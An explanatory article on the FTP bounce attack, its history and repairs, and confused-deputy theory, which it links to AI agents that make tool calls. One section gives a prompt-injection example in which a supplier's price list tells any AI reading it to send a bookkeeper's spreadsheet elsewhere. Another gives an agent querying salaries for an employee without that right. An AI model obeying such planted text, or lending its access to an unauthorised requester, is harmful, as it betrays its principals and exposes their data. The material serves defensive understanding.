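# The FTP bounce attack and AI agents that open network connections for someone else

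## How FTP lets a client choose where a server connects

The File Transfer Protocol (FTP) is a set of rules for copying files between computers over a network. Engineers at MIT proposed the first mechanisms in 1971 for the ARPANET, the research network that preceded the internet. *File Transfer Protocol* (Postel and Reynolds, 1985) defines the version that became an internet standard. A program called the client sends commands for the user, and another called the server holds files and carries out the commands.

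An FTP client can use one command to tell the server which machine to connect to for a file transfer, and this can be a third machine. The feature had legitimate uses, but it also made possible the bounce attack, in which someone uses the server's network position to reach a machine without authorisation. AI agents raise a similar question because they also open network connections for someone else.

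### Two connections for one file

An IP address is a number that identifies a machine on a network, and a port is a number from 0 to 65,535 that identifies one program or service on that machine. O'Reilly's *Application addressing with TCP ports* compares the address to a company's main phone number and the port to an extension.

FTP uses two connections, while many protocols use only one. The control connection carries commands and the server's replies. The client opens it, normally to port 21 on the server, and the user logs in over it. It must stay open during a transfer. Files travel only over the data connection, which often lasts for only one transfer. Day (2020) recalls in *FTP RIP* that the designers gave commands their own connection to keep them from getting stuck behind data.

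Either side can open the data connection, and in active mode the server does. The client picks a port on its own machine and listens there for an incoming connection. It then sends its address and the port number in a PORT command over the control connection. The server acknowledges the command but doesn't connect to that address and port until the client sends a transfer request, such as a request to retrieve a file. If the connection attempt fails, the server rejects the transfer request with an error code, according to Bernstein's *The PASV, RETR, REST, and PORT verbs*. If it succeeds, the file is transferred and the server reports completion over the control connection.

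Postel and Reynolds set default ports for both ends in their standard and wrote that "under normal circumstances" nobody needs the PORT command. But TCP, the protocol underneath both connections, keeps a closed connection's pair of ports out of use for a while, so a client that wants a second file straight away needs a new port. By the mid-1990s most clients picked a new port for every transfer and announced it with PORT, as *Firewall-Friendly FTP* (Bellovin, 1994) describes.

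In passive mode the client opens the data connection. It sends the PASV command, which takes no argument. The server starts listening on a new port and replies with its address and the port number. The client connects there and sends the transfer request. The server makes no outgoing connection. Bellovin recommended passive mode because firewalls, which filter traffic between a network and the outside, generally cannot let in connections to arbitrary ports but easily handle outgoing ones. The download program curl now uses passive mode by default, according to curl's *Two connections*.

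### A destination in six numbers

The argument of a PORT command is six decimal numbers with commas between them. The first four are the IP address, which in the version of the internet protocol that FTP assumes is 32 bits long, or four groups of eight bits. The last two are the port, which is 16 bits long, or two groups of eight. Eight bits can hold any value from 0 to 255, so the fifth number counts blocks of 256 and the sixth counts what is left over:

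port = 256 × (fifth number) + (sixth number)

Take the argument 192,0,2,10,195,80. The address is 192.0.2.10, which exists only for use in examples. The port is 256 × 195 + 80, or 49,920 + 80, which is 50,000. Going the other way, a client that wants to announce port 50,000 divides by 256 and gets 195 with a remainder of 80. (The formal grammar in the 1985 standard allows only numbers from 1 to 255, which would rule out the zero in this address. Bernstein says flatly that the grammar is wrong.)

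An ordinary download needs only a port number in the argument, because the server already has the address of the client that connected to it. The argument also includes a full address, so the client can name another machine. Postel and Reynolds intended this. They write that the data port "need not be in the same host" that sends the commands, and they make the user responsible for ensuring that something is listening there.

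The standard requires much less of the server. The server controls access to its own files and may require a login before it does anything. For PORT, however, the standard lists only five replies: acceptance, two kinds of syntax error, a notice that the service is unavailable, and a notice that the user has not logged in. None of these means that the server refuses to connect to a valid destination. PORT was also part of the minimum that Postel and Reynolds required every server to support, while PASV was optional.

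### Why the data port may be on another machine

The oldest reason for letting the client choose was to send files to printers. Some ARPANET users worked at terminals attached to a small machine called a Terminal Interface Processor, or TIP, which had very little memory and no file system. A printer or card reader could be wired permanently to one of its ports. Day (2001), in *FTP data port*, explains that PORT, then called SOCK, existed so that the user could direct a server's output to the printer's port. Bob Braden, who worked on the specification in 1973 and 1974, confirmed that a user on one host could have a server on a second host send a file to a printer on a third machine (Braden, 2001, *FTP data port*). Day thought the designers should have deleted the command once the TIPs were gone. He believed application programs should never pass network addresses to one another, just as programs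 should not exchange raw memory addresses.

By then the command had a second use, the third-party transfer, in which a client arranges for a file to pass directly between two other machines. Thomas and Clements (1973) first proposed this in *FTP Server-Server Interaction*. They gave an example to show why it would be useful, conceding that it might look "of limited utility". In the example, a command program called a Resource Sharing Executive would present files on many machines as one file system. A user at one site might type a single command to append a file at a second site to a file at a third. The program would then have to get two FTP servers to "act cooperatively on its behalf". The protocol at the time did not allow this, because it treated the two ends of a data connection differently and had no way to make a server take the user's end.

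Their remedy was a command that made one server listen, as a client would. Two months later, after a meeting, Bressler and Thomas (1973) reported in *FTP Server-Server Interaction-II* that there was agreement on such a command, called PASSIVE, with PASV as a possible short form. So passive mode, which later became popular because of firewalls, was originally meant for third-party transfers. In 1989 an internet standard required every server to support it, in a clause reproduced in Connected: Internet Encyclopedia's *PASV Command*. Bernstein, in *PASV security and PORT security*, says the reason for this requirement was third-party transfer.

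Both 1973 memos optionally let the user tell the listening server its expected partner's address, so that the server can refuse connections from anyone else. This protects the file from a stranger who connects first. Neither memo has the connecting server check whether it should contact the address the user supplies.

The 1985 standard keeps both uses, the printer and the transfer between two hosts "neither of which is a local host", but does not discuss what the user gains by leaving the local machine out. *FTP Security Considerations* (Allman and Ostermann, 1999) explains that a third-party transfer reduces traffic, and that it helps most when the client has a slow link such as a modem. A 100-megabyte file takes about four hours to cross a modem link of 56 kilobits per second. Copying it between two remote servers through a home computer would therefore take four hours to download and at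 least as long to upload. With a third-party transfer, only a few short commands cross the modem link.

The arrangement forms a triangle. The client, C, is at the top, with servers A and B at the two lower corners. The two sloping sides are control connections, from C to A and from C to B. The base is the data connection, and the file moves along it without ever passing through C. To copy a file from B to A, the machines go through these steps:

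1. C opens a control connection to each server and logs in to both.
2. C sends PASV to A. A starts listening and replies with its address and port, written as six numbers.
3. C copies those six numbers into a PORT command and sends it to B, which acknowledges it.
4. C sends A the command to store a file and sends B the command to retrieve one.
5. B connects to A, and the file goes across.

For B, this is an ordinary active-mode transfer. B receives a PORT command and a request for a file, just as it would if C wanted the file for itself, except that the six numbers in the command give A's address instead of C's. C has logged in to A and so has permission to use it, but the PORT command contains no evidence of that login.

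The user at the top of the triangle doesn't have to be a person. Postel and Reynolds define a user as "a person or a process on behalf of a person" who wants to transfer files. They prefer that people work through a client program, because "the protocol design is weighted towards automata", meaning programs that act without someone typing each command. Each reply therefore begins with a three-digit code, which a program can use to determine its next step, and continues with a line of text for a human reader. The client programs of 1985 followed fixed procedures, and the person running them or a programmer had decided in advance what they would request.

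### AI agents, principals and tool calls

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by choosing actions one after another. Willison (2025) writes in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool here is any function that other software makes available to the model, such as web search or file download. The loop ends when the agent reaches the goal or meets another stopping condition.

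The agent's principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts, and an agent can have more than one. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's description of how its Claude models should behave, lists three types: Anthropic itself, the operators who build products on the model, and the users who talk to it. Other people in a conversation are not principals, and neither are web pages, documents or search results.

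A tool call is structured text, generated by a model, that names a tool to run and gives its arguments. The surrounding software, which Willison calls the harness, runs the tool rather than the model, and feeds the result back to the model. Suppose a bookkeeper asks an agent to fetch a supplier's price list and copy the prices into a spreadsheet. The model writes a call that names a download tool and gives the address of the price list as its argument. The harness opens the connection, saves the file and returns its contents. The model then uses the contents to write another call that fills in the spreadsheet. The bookkeeper may have typed the address, or the agent may have found it on the supplier's website.

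In a prompt injection, an agent treats text in material it reads as an instruction, though its principal did not give it. For example, the price list might contain a line asking any AI that opens the file to also send the spreadsheet to an outside address, which the bookkeeper did not want. Under Anthropic's rules, Claude should treat instructions inside a document, an email or a tool result as information about that material, and decide what to do based on its principals' guidance. The rule describes intended behaviour, and to follow it the model has to distinguish its principals' words from the file's every time it reads something.

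## The bounce attack, the misleading PORT command and their repairs

In a bounce attack, a client uses the PORT command to make a server connect to a third machine without authorisation. Several widely used FTP servers now refuse such connections unless their operator changes a setting. The usual repair also stops third-party transfers.

### What the third machine sees

The attacker controls the client. The FTP server belongs to someone else and follows the standard. Often the attacker needs only an anonymous login, which public file servers allow. The target is a third machine, such as a mail server or a web server.

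The attacker has a control connection to the FTP server, and the FTP server opens a data connection to the target, so the attacker never connects to the target directly. The target's records therefore contain the FTP server's address, normally with port 20, the port from which FTP servers make data connections. To learn who was behind the connection, the target's administrator would need the FTP server's records, which someone else keeps. Allman and Ostermann give this as one reason the attack is useful.

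The other reason is that it gets past access rules based on network addresses. In the 1990s several common services granted access based on the IP address or host name at the other end. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which published warnings about security flaws, lists some of these services in a guide to problems with PORT (CERT/CC, 1998), including rlogin, for logging in to another machine, and NFS, for sharing files. A bounced connection comes from the FTP server's address, so a service that grants access to that address would treat it like any other connection from the server.

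Firewalls can fail in the same way. In one of CERT/CC's examples, a site keeps its public FTP server behind its firewall, along with an internal web server on port 8080. The firewall blocks outside connections to port 8080 but lets outsiders reach the FTP server. An outsider connects to the FTP server and has it connect to the web server. This second connection doesn't cross the firewall, so the firewall can't block it.

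A bounced connection is cruder than a direct one because data travels over it in only one direction, as Hobbit (1995) noted in *The FTP Bounce Attack*. The attacker can't exchange messages with the target, but can have the FTP server send the target a file. If the file contains commands that the target's service understands, the service may carry them out. Allman and Ostermann give the example of a file of mail commands, uploaded to the FTP server beforehand, that could get a forged message into a mail system.

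Even without a suitable file, the attacker can use the FTP server to scan the target's ports. The server reports to its client whether each data connection succeeded, so repeated attempts show which ports accept connections. To the target, the scan appears to come from the FTP server. In each of these cases, the server uses its network position for someone who lacks it, which makes it what computer scientists call a confused deputy.

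### From Hobbit's posting to the 1999 memo

An author writing as Hobbit posted his account of the bounce attack to the Bugtraq mailing list on 12 July 1995. In his example, a company's FTP server in the United States follows American export controls by refusing to send encryption source code to foreign addresses, but it will send the code to an American university. A foreign user has the university's FTP server contact the company's, so the request comes from an American address. Hobbit wanted the example to make readers "sit up and notice" that parts of the protocol were badly designed. He blamed the specification for "allowing control connections to come from anywhere and data connections to go anywhere".

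Hobbit didn't present the idea as new. He called the mechanism "probably well-known", said that hardly anyone seemed interested in fixing it, and thanked a correspondent for a discussion a couple of months earlier. He had already published some repairs for wu-ftpd, a popular free FTP server. His 1995 paper is therefore an early detailed description of the attack, but it is less clear when the attack was discovered. Alfred Huger (1997) of the company Secure Networks, writing on a mailing list, believed that Hobbit's paper was the first to really describe the problem and thought Hobbit might also have discovered it, but wasn't sure.

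CERT/CC published an official warning, *FTP Bounce* (1997), almost two and a half years later, on 10 December 1997. It acknowledged that people had been discussing the problem for several years. The guide with the port 8080 example followed in 1998. In May 1999, Allman and Ostermann published a memo with suggestions for people who write or run FTP servers. The memo was informational, so it did not change the 1985 standard.

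### A flaw that complied with the standard

The bounce attack was possible because of the FTP specification, not a programming mistake. To comply with the specification, a server had to be able to connect to arbitrary machines and ports, which left it open to the attack. CERT/CC's advisory describes this behaviour as "RFC compliant", after the Requests for Comments, the series of memos in which internet standards appear. A programmer who removed the ability to prevent the attack produced a server that no longer met the standard.

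CERT/CC concluded that there was "no clear-cut solution". On security grounds alone, it preferred servers that could not connect to arbitrary machines. It warned that this might break applications that relied on the standard behaviour, though it had received no first-hand reports of that happening. The 1998 guide also suggests that the standard can be read as requiring software to include the feature in usable form, without requiring anyone who runs the software to use it. A vendor could then comply by shipping the feature with a switch to turn it off.

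CERT/CC sorted vendors' servers into three groups:

- **Strict conformance.** The server connects to third machines, as the standard requires. Some vendors in this group changed their other network services to reject connections from port 20.
- **Strict suppression.** The server connects only to the client that sent the PORT command.
- **Variable behaviour.** The operator chooses between the two, usually with a command-line option, and the vendor sets the default. CERT/CC advised operators to check which default they had.

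CERT/CC printed statements from vendors with the advisory, and their responses differed widely. Microsoft had blocked third-party connections by requiring the address in a PORT command to match the client's. FreeBSD refused them from version 2.2.0 on unless the operator asked for the old behaviour. Cray's server was in the first group, and the company was working to move it to the third. IBM wrote that all its AIX servers were vulnerable and that it was working on fixes. Sun had blocked connections to low-numbered ports in its newest release and in patches for older ones, but its server would still connect to other ports on any machine. Sun suggested wu-ftpd to sites that didn't need third-party connections.

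OpenBSD's developers left the PORT command alone and instead changed the services that might be targets, so that these checked for connections from port 20. They then declared their system not vulnerable. The check protects services on an OpenBSD machine from connections made by any FTP server, but it doesn't protect machines running other systems from connections made by an OpenBSD FTP server.

### Misleading commands and forged packets

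"Spoofing" can mean several kinds of deception about addresses, which are easy to confuse in FTP. In the bounce attack, the attacker sends a PORT command that gives someone else's address as the destination for a later connection. Every packet still carries its true source address, including those the server sends to the target. The flaw is that the server connects to the destination without checking whether the client has any right to it.

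A PORT command can also mislead a firewall. Some firewalls read passing FTP commands to find the address and port for the data connection. Cisco's *ASA 9 x Configure FTP TFTP Services* explains that without this inspection, users behind an ASA firewall can reach outside FTP servers only in passive mode. With inspection, the firewall takes an outgoing PORT command as a sign that someone inside has requested a file, and lets the server's data connection in.

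CERT/CC describes how an outsider could exploit this with a Java applet, a small program that 1990s browsers downloaded from a web page and ran. When someone at the protected site visits the attacker's page, the applet secretly opens an FTP control connection to the attacker's machine and sends a PORT command that names a service behind the firewall. Because the request came from inside, the firewall then admits a connection it would normally block.

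Unlike in the bounce attack, the FTP server belongs to the attacker, who doesn't need to trick it. The client is an innocent user's computer, and the firewall misinterprets the PORT command. The command does come from the user's computer and may even name that computer's own address, but the user never meant to send it.

Browsers already normally allowed an applet to connect only to the server that had delivered it. The applet in CERT/CC's example obeys that rule, since it contacts only the attacker's machine. David Martin and two colleagues had analysed such attacks in a paper they announced in November 1996, in a message that Riddle (1996) forwarded as *Paper on Java risks to firewalls*. They placed the weakness "neither in the Java implementation nor in the firewall as such" but in the combination of the two. In their slides for the paper, *Blocking Java Applets at the Firewall*, Martin,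 Rajagopalan and Rubin (1997) argued that Java-enabled browsers turned attacks by outsiders into attacks by insiders. They concluded that a firewall could no longer trust a request merely because it came from inside, and that general solutions would require changes on users' own computers.

"Port-command spoofing" is a convenient name for both a PORT command that names someone else's address and one that software sends without its user's knowledge. Cisco's firewall manuals use a similar phrase, "command spoofing", more narrowly, for a PORT command that comes from the server instead of the client. Cisco's 4700 appliance denies the connection when this happens, according to its manual. This check would not catch a bounce attack or the applet, since the client sends the PORT command in both.

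The guide to Cisco's firewall management program has a separate entry, "FTP Improper Address Specified", for a PORT command that names another host's address. It classes the event as informational, while it classes other entries in the same list as attacks. The firewall's log message, however, describes a mismatched address as a sign of an attempt to get around the site's security policy. EventTracker's *Event ID*, a reference page on that message, adds an example in which an attacker changes a packet in transit and inserts false "source information". This wording can confuse readers because a PORT command contains a destination.

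Forging a packet's source address is a separate technique that doesn't require FTP. The sender writes a false address in the packet's source field. DISA's *Cisco ASA Firewall Security Technical Implementation Guide* (2024), from the US Defense Department's information systems agency, describes a common use in which attackers send packets to many machines with a victim's address as the source, and the replies flood the victim. As a countermeasure, a network device looks up which interface it would use to reply to the stated source, and drops the packet if it arrived on a different one. This check can't detect a bounce attack, because the FTP server's packets carry its real address and arrive on the expected interface.

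Allman and Ostermann also distinguish between the two. They use "spoof" to mean that an attacking machine takes on the address of a machine inside an organisation to download restricted files. To counter this, they recommend authenticating users securely and relying less on addresses.

### What each repair costs

The most direct repair is for the server to compare the address in each PORT command with the address at the other end of the control connection, and to refuse the command if they differ. Hobbit listed this defence first. He acknowledged that it "breaks the concept of proxy FTP", another name for third-party transfer, but had little sympathy for its users. He also made clear that the check keeps a site's server from being used to attack others, but doesn't stop someone from attacking that site through a different server.

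The same-address rule sometimes cuts off ordinary users too. Many networks use address translation, in which a router gives each machine a private address and replaces it with a shared public one on outgoing traffic. If a client puts its private address in a PORT command and the router doesn't correct it, the address in the command won't match the one the server sees. Tony (2012), an administrator posting on Cisco's support forum, described what looks like a case of this. His firewall was ending the sessions of some clients in active mode, and the logged PORT command contained a private address. The server couldn't have reached that address over the internet, so the transfer would probably have failed even without the rule. Proxies cause similar trouble. ProFTPD, a free FTP server, has a module that changes the address it records for clients behind a proxy, and according to its manual, operators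 should exempt those clients from the rule.

Allman and Ostermann suggest that servers refuse data connections to ports below 1024. Those ports belong to well-known services such as mail and network news, and a client normally receives files on a higher port. They suggest that the server refuse with code 504, which the standard already defined for a command that the server doesn't implement with the given argument. This rule hardly affects ordinary users, and it still allows third-party transfers to high ports. But many services run on higher ports, and Allman and Ostermann say that these stay exposed.

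From 2001 until February 2021, the FTP server in Synchronet, a bulletin-board program, used only the low-port rule. A user then pointed out that bounce attacks on other ports were still possible and that some security scanners reported this as a potential vulnerability. The lead developer responded by adding the same-address rule, as Swindell (2021) explains in *Disable FTP Bounce (FXP) support by default*. Operators can still permit connections to other addresses, but only for users logged in with their own accounts. In 1997 another vendor, MadGoat, told CERT/CC that its current version restricted only the ports and that a version blocking connections to third machines was due within a week.

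Another option is to disable PORT and have clients use passive mode. Clients that support only active mode then can't transfer files to or from the server, and the server can no longer open the data connection in a third-party transfer. In 1995 Hobbit thought too many clients couldn't yet use passive mode. By 1999 Allman and Ostermann judged that it was enough for most transfers, and curl's passive default suggests that disabling PORT now causes even fewer problems.

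Some servers restrict certain files to certain networks, for instance to keep a document inside an organisation. Allman and Ostermann recommend that these servers check the remote address on both the control and data connections before sending anything. Suppose the organisation's machines have addresses beginning with 198.51.100, and a client at 198.51.100.7 requests an internal document but names 192.0.2.10 in its PORT command. A server that checks only the control connection would send the document outside, while one that also checks the data connection would refuse. The check also stops employees from sending such a file to an outside machine for a good reason, and it still depends on addresses, which an attacker may be able to forge.

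Operators can also limit uploads. To send chosen commands to a target, an attacker generally has to upload a file containing them to the FTP server and then have the server send that file to the target. CERT/CC advised sites to accept anonymous uploads only where absolutely necessary. A milder measure is to let the public upload files to a directory but not download them. The sample anonymous-access configuration in the ProFTPD manual does this, though visitors then can't use the directory to exchange files. Neither measure prevents a port scan, which needs no uploaded file. Allman and Ostermann add that an attacker could still send random data, which causes problems for some services.

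Separating networks limits the damage even if the FTP server has not been repaired. CERT/CC recommended placing machines that serve the public, such as FTP, web and incoming mail servers, on one side of a strong boundary and internal machines on the other. If an FTP server still connects to third machines, the firewall should block its traffic to any service that relies on addresses for authentication. This separation takes planning and equipment, and it does not protect targets elsewhere on the internet.

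Finally, a potential target can refuse connections from port 20, as OpenBSD's services did. Hobbit proposed that FTP servers themselves refuse control connections from other FTP servers' data ports. He argued that telling everyone to fix their servers was "the wrong answer", since some old ones would always remain. A target's owner can apply this repair without waiting for anyone else, but has to apply it to every service that needs protection.

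### Four requests under each rule

A worked example makes it easier to compare the repairs. All the addresses below come from ranges that exist only for documentation. An organisation runs an FTP server at 198.51.100.5. On the same network, the machine at 198.51.100.20 accepts mail on port 25 and runs an internal web server on port 8080. A client at 192.0.2.10, outside the organisation, logs in to the FTP server and sends one of four PORT commands:

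- The first names the client's own address and port 50000, for an ordinary download.
- Two others name the internal machine, with port 25 in one and port 8080 in the other. The client has no authorisation to reach either.
- The last names port 50100 on a second FTP server, at 203.0.113.30. The user has an account there and wants to copy a file to it directly.

Ideally the FTP server would make the first and last of these connections and neither of the two to the internal machine.

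| Rule | Client, port 50000 | Internal machine, port 25 | Internal machine, port 8080 | Second FTP server, port 50100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 standard, no added rule | connects | connects | connects | connects |
| No ports below 1024 | connects | refuses | connects | connects |
| Client's own address only | connects | refuses | refuses | refuses |
| PORT disabled | refuses; client can use passive mode | refuses | refuses | refuses |
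| Both connections inside the organisation, for a restricted file | refuses | refuses | refuses | refuses |
| No retrieval of uploaded files | connects | connects, but can't send an uploaded file | connects, but can't send an uploaded file | connects |
| Firewall between FTP server and internal machines | connects | firewall blocks it | firewall blocks it | connects |
| Client's own address, or a site the operator has named | connects | refuses | refuses | connects |

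The low-port rule stops the connection to the mail service but not the one to the web server on port 8080. The same-address rule stops both, but it also blocks the transfer that the user wanted. Using both rules gives the same results here as the same-address rule alone, because adding the low-port rule changes the result only when a PORT command names a low port on the client's own machine. In the row for a restricted file, the server refuses everything because this client is outside the organisation.

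In the last two columns, both PORT commands name an address other than the client's and a port above 1023. They differ in whether the user has permission to use the machine at that address, which the command doesn't show. A server that checks only the address and port therefore can't tell the attack on port 8080 from the wanted transfer. Software that checks only the destination in an AI agent's tool call has much the same problem.

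Two rows give the ideal result, and both depend on a decision someone made beforehand. With the firewall, an administrator has drawn a boundary around the internal machines, which wouldn't help if the target were an unrelated company's web server. With named sites, the operator has listed the second FTP server as an acceptable destination. Since version 1.3.7rc1, ProFTPD has let operators define a group of addresses and permit third-party transfers only to those addresses. The operator has to know the partners in advance, and the rule can't check whether a particular user has an account on the second server or wants this file to go there.

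### Current defaults

According to its manual, ProFTPD by default refuses a PORT command if the address isn't the client's own or the port is below 1024. It answers with an "Invalid port" error and logs the attempt as an address mismatch or a bounce attack. The same limits apply to EPRT, a later version of the command that also handles newer kinds of address. An operator can lift the address rule, but the manual calls this "generally considered a bad idea, security-wise". No setting lifts the port rule. ProFTPD's *FXP (Site-to-Site Transfers)* gives the bounce attack as the reason third-party transfers are off by default.

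The FTP service in Microsoft's web server software for Windows has a similar default. Microsoft's *FTP Data Channel Security* states that the client's address must match on the control and data connections, in both active and passive mode, and that this prevents third-party transfers. Version 7 of the FTP service introduced the setting, and Microsoft advises administrators not to change it. Microsoft objects to third-party transfers because the two servers can't authenticate each other. In passive mode, the rule serves the same purpose as the optional address check in the 1973 memos.

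The manual for vsftpd, a free server for Unix-like systems, describes the same pair of checks. By default, the server allows PORT but connects only to the client, and it accepts a passive data connection only from the address that holds the control connection. Operators can set an option to disable either check, and the manual warns of both options, "Only enable if you know what you are doing!"

Few people now miss the third-party transfers that these defaults block. NcFTP's *allow-incoming-proxy-data-connections*, a manual page for another FTP server, says such transfers are no longer widely used and recommends leaving them off.

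New defaults don't reach servers that nobody updates or configures well. *FTP: The Forgotten Cloud*, by Springall, Durumeric and Halderman, surveyed FTP on the internet as of 2015 and found more than 13 million servers, of which 1.1 million allowed anonymous access. Their slides on the same work report that about 143,000 servers were still vulnerable to the bounce attack. A tester normally has to log in before a server will act on a PORT command, so most of these were probably anonymous servers, and they would make up about 13% of that group. Some were behind firewalls or address-translating routers, and an outsider could use them to reach machines that were not directly reachable from the internet.

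## The confused deputy: naming a destination without the right to reach it

A confused deputy is a program that uses its own authority to carry out a request from someone who lacks that authority. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 article about a compiler that destroyed a company's billing records. The FTP server in a bounce attack is also a confused deputy, although the same server can make the same kind of connection harmlessly.

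### The compiler and the billing file

Hardy calls his story "nearly true", with inessential details changed. It took place about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute. They could also give the compiler the name of a file for optional debugging output.

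The compiler was in a directory called SYSX. Hardy's team had set it up to collect statistics on which language features people used and write them to a file there called STAT. To allow this, they gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in its own directory.

SYSX also contained the billing file, BILL. A user who had learned this file's name gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The operating system let the compiler open BILL because the compiler had the license, and the debugging output replaced the billing information.

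Hardy considers several ways to fix the problem by having the compiler check the names it receives, and he rejects them all. The compiler can't refuse every file in another directory, because users have good reasons to send output to other directories. It can't refuse every file in SYSX either. The name SYSX didn't exist when programmers wrote that part of the compiler, and someone with legitimate access to the directory might want output there. Refusing only BILL would leave other sensitive files exposed, and somebody would have to change the compiler whenever a new one appeared.

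Hardy says the code that wrote the debugging output was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when the team added the license. To notice this, someone would have had to examine every case where the compiler wrote a file. Changing the operating system's rules caused similar problems. Each new clause that let programs open files made some secure programs insecure, and each new restriction broke legitimate ones. The last time Hardy wrote out the conditions for opening a file, he needed fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

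An FTP server can become unsafe in the same way without any change to its code. An administrator who installs it behind a firewall, or adds its address to another machine's list of trusted hosts, gives it authority its programmers didn't know about.

### Designation and authority

The compiler had both the permissions of the user who ran it and the license's permission to write in SYSX. Hardy's team meant it to use the license for statistics and the user's permissions for debugging output, but the compiler had no way to specify to the operating system which one it was using for a particular file.

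Miller, Yee and Shapiro describe this in *Capability Myths Demolished* as a separation of designation from authority. Designating a resource means indicating which one you mean, for instance by giving a file name. Authority is the ability to access it. In Hardy's story, the user designated the file by typing BILL, which anyone who knew the name could do, and the authority came from the license.

They call authority "ambient" when a program exercises it without selecting it. They compare this to a world of doors without keys, in which a door opens by itself for anyone allowed through. Unix file permissions work this way. A program tries to open a file without presenting a credential, and the attempt succeeds or fails.

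A narrower license would not have been enough. If the compiler had been able to write only to STAT, the billing file would have been safe, but a user could still have named STAT and overwritten the statistics. Hardy notes that any other solution must protect STAT too. The compiler needs to write to STAT to do its work, so the remedy has to control when the compiler uses that permission.

### Choosing an authority or passing a capability

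Tymshare first added a system call, a request a program makes to the operating system, that let the compiler "switch hats" by choosing which of its two authorities to use. If the compiler opened the debugging file under the user's authority, a request for BILL would fail, as it should.

Hardy objected that the call made the system more complicated and that some applications soon needed more than two authorities. Programs also had authority over things other than files, through other mechanisms, and it wasn't obvious how to extend the idea to those. The changes affected many parts of the operating system.

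An FTP server on an ordinary network also can't connect to a target under the client's permissions instead of its own. Requiring a PORT command to name the client's own address is a rough substitute, since it limits the server to a machine that the client is already using.

Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable references that both identify a resource and give their holder the right to use it. In his solution, the compiler writes the statistics through its own capability for STAT and the debugging output through a capability the user passes to it. It handles no file names, and nothing has to check permissions when it writes. A user who isn't allowed to write to BILL has no capability for it and so can't pass one to the compiler.

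Unix has something close to this in the file descriptor, a number that stands for a file a program already has open. UT Austin's lecture slides *The Confused Deputy* apply it to Hardy's example. A small launcher program opens the debugging file and passes its descriptor to the compiler. The compiler can't access another file by guessing a different number.

Hardy had feared that capabilities would take up most of a system's storage, but he reports that his capability systems were usually smaller than equivalent ones based on access lists, because capabilities replaced many special-purpose mechanisms. His company, Key Logic, had built an operating system on this principle, so he wasn't a neutral judge. He also warned that systems that added capabilities to traditional mechanisms sometimes got more of the disadvantages of both than the advantages.

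### A formal condition, applied to the FTP server

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, give a formal condition for confused deputy attacks on AI agents. They write R for the set of permissions. If the pair (a, b) is in R, then a may access b. A confused deputy attack occurs when an agent accesses a target at a user's request and

(user, target) ∉ R, but (agent, target) ∈ R.

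The user has no right to the target, but the agent does, and it acts on the user's request anyway. In their example, an employee asks an agent for everyone's salary. The employee has no permission to use the personnel database, but the agent does, for administrative work. If the agent runs the query, it is a confused deputy.

The condition is too broad by itself. Everyone who ran Hardy's compiler caused it to write to STAT, which they had no right to change directly. That meets the condition, but Tymshare wanted the compiler to do this. Similarly, a bank's website shows a customer one balance from a database the customer can't open. In Karp's 2019 mailing-list thread *Testing for a confused deputy vulnerability*, William Leslie proposed excluding these cases by also requiring that the request was not intended to give limited access to the resource.

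A similar requirement appears in CWE's *Unintended Proxy or Intermediary ('Confused Deputy')*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses. Forwarding requests is often legitimate, and CWE counts it as a vulnerability only under three conditions:

- The intermediary has different access from the requester, for example because it runs on a different system.
- The attacker can't make the request to the target directly.
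- The attacker can make a request that the intermediary isn't explicitly meant to forward.

In the earlier example, an outside client bounces a connection to an internal mail service. The pair (client, mail service) is not in R, but (server, mail service) is. The operator set up the FTP server to deliver files and never meant to give outsiders access to the mail service, so the server is a confused deputy.

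Like the compiler, the FTP server has authority from two sources. The client's login determines which files the server may send. The server's network position determines which machines it can reach and which of them trust its address. This second authority is ambient, meaning that it applies automatically whenever the server opens a connection. The PORT command designates a destination but doesn't specify this authority, and the server doesn't select it either.

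CWE gives the FTP bounce attack as its first example of this weakness. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, by Rajani, Garg and Rezk, also lists it. The word "confused" is a little misleading, since the server in a bounce attack may be following the standard exactly. Mark Miller remarked in the discussion under Karp's *Confused deputy* (2026) that the attack "has nothing to do with confusing the deputy".

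### Cases near the boundary

In an ordinary third-party transfer, the client has the right to use server A, so server B isn't a confused deputy when it connects there. But B would also connect if the client lacked that right. Whether B is a confused deputy can also depend on A's rules. In Hobbit's export-control example, A doesn't send the file to foreign addresses, so B is a confused deputy when it gets the file for a foreign client.

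When a client names its own machine as the destination, the FTP server isn't a confused deputy, because the client already controls that machine. A firewall might be one, however. In CERT/CC's Java example, the PORT command can name the user's own computer, and the firewall then uses its authority to let in an outsider's connection.

A client might bounce a connection to a public web server only to keep its own address out of the server's records. It could have connected directly, so it gains no access, and neither the formal condition nor CWE's second condition is met. CWE does list hiding one's activities as a consequence of the weakness in the same entry. This use of the bounce attack misleads anyone who reads the records, but it is not a confused deputy attack in the strict sense.

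An open mail relay is a mail server that forwards messages from anyone to anyone. Usually a stranger could send the message straight to the recipient's mail server, so the relay doesn't give the stranger any access they lacked. It becomes a confused deputy if the recipient's server blocks the stranger but accepts mail from the relay, and the relay's operator never meant to serve strangers.

In Karp's short definition, a confused deputy "uses its permissions on a resource designated by somebody else". A server that writes to the wrong file because of an arithmetic error doesn't qualify, because nobody else chose that file. Without this limit, the term could apply much more broadly. CWE notes that most vulnerabilities that need an active attacker could be seen as cases of a confused deputy, because the vulnerable program already has permission to run code or open files.

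Specialists still disagree about some cases. In *Is this a confused deputy?*, Karp (2025) describes Alice, who has a file for each letter of the alphabet and records each word in the files for the letters it contains. She asks Bob's service which files to update, and Bob maliciously names a wrong one. Gernot Heiser called Bob a "malicious trustee", since Alice had in effect given him authority over all her data. Karp replied that Bob had no permission to write to the files and could only tell Alice which ones to write. Another participant objected that Alice had asked for the instructions and was responsible for checking them. Karp's reading fits the formal condition better, because Bob gets a file changed that he has no right to change, and Alice's request doesn't give him that right.

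### The same structure on the web

In server-side request forgery (SSRF), an outsider makes a server send a network request to a destination the outsider chooses. Suppose a company's website fetches any web address a visitor enters and displays the result. A visitor enters the address of an administration page on the company's internal network. The visitor can't reach that page directly, but the web server can because of its position on the network, so it fetches the page and displays it to the visitor.

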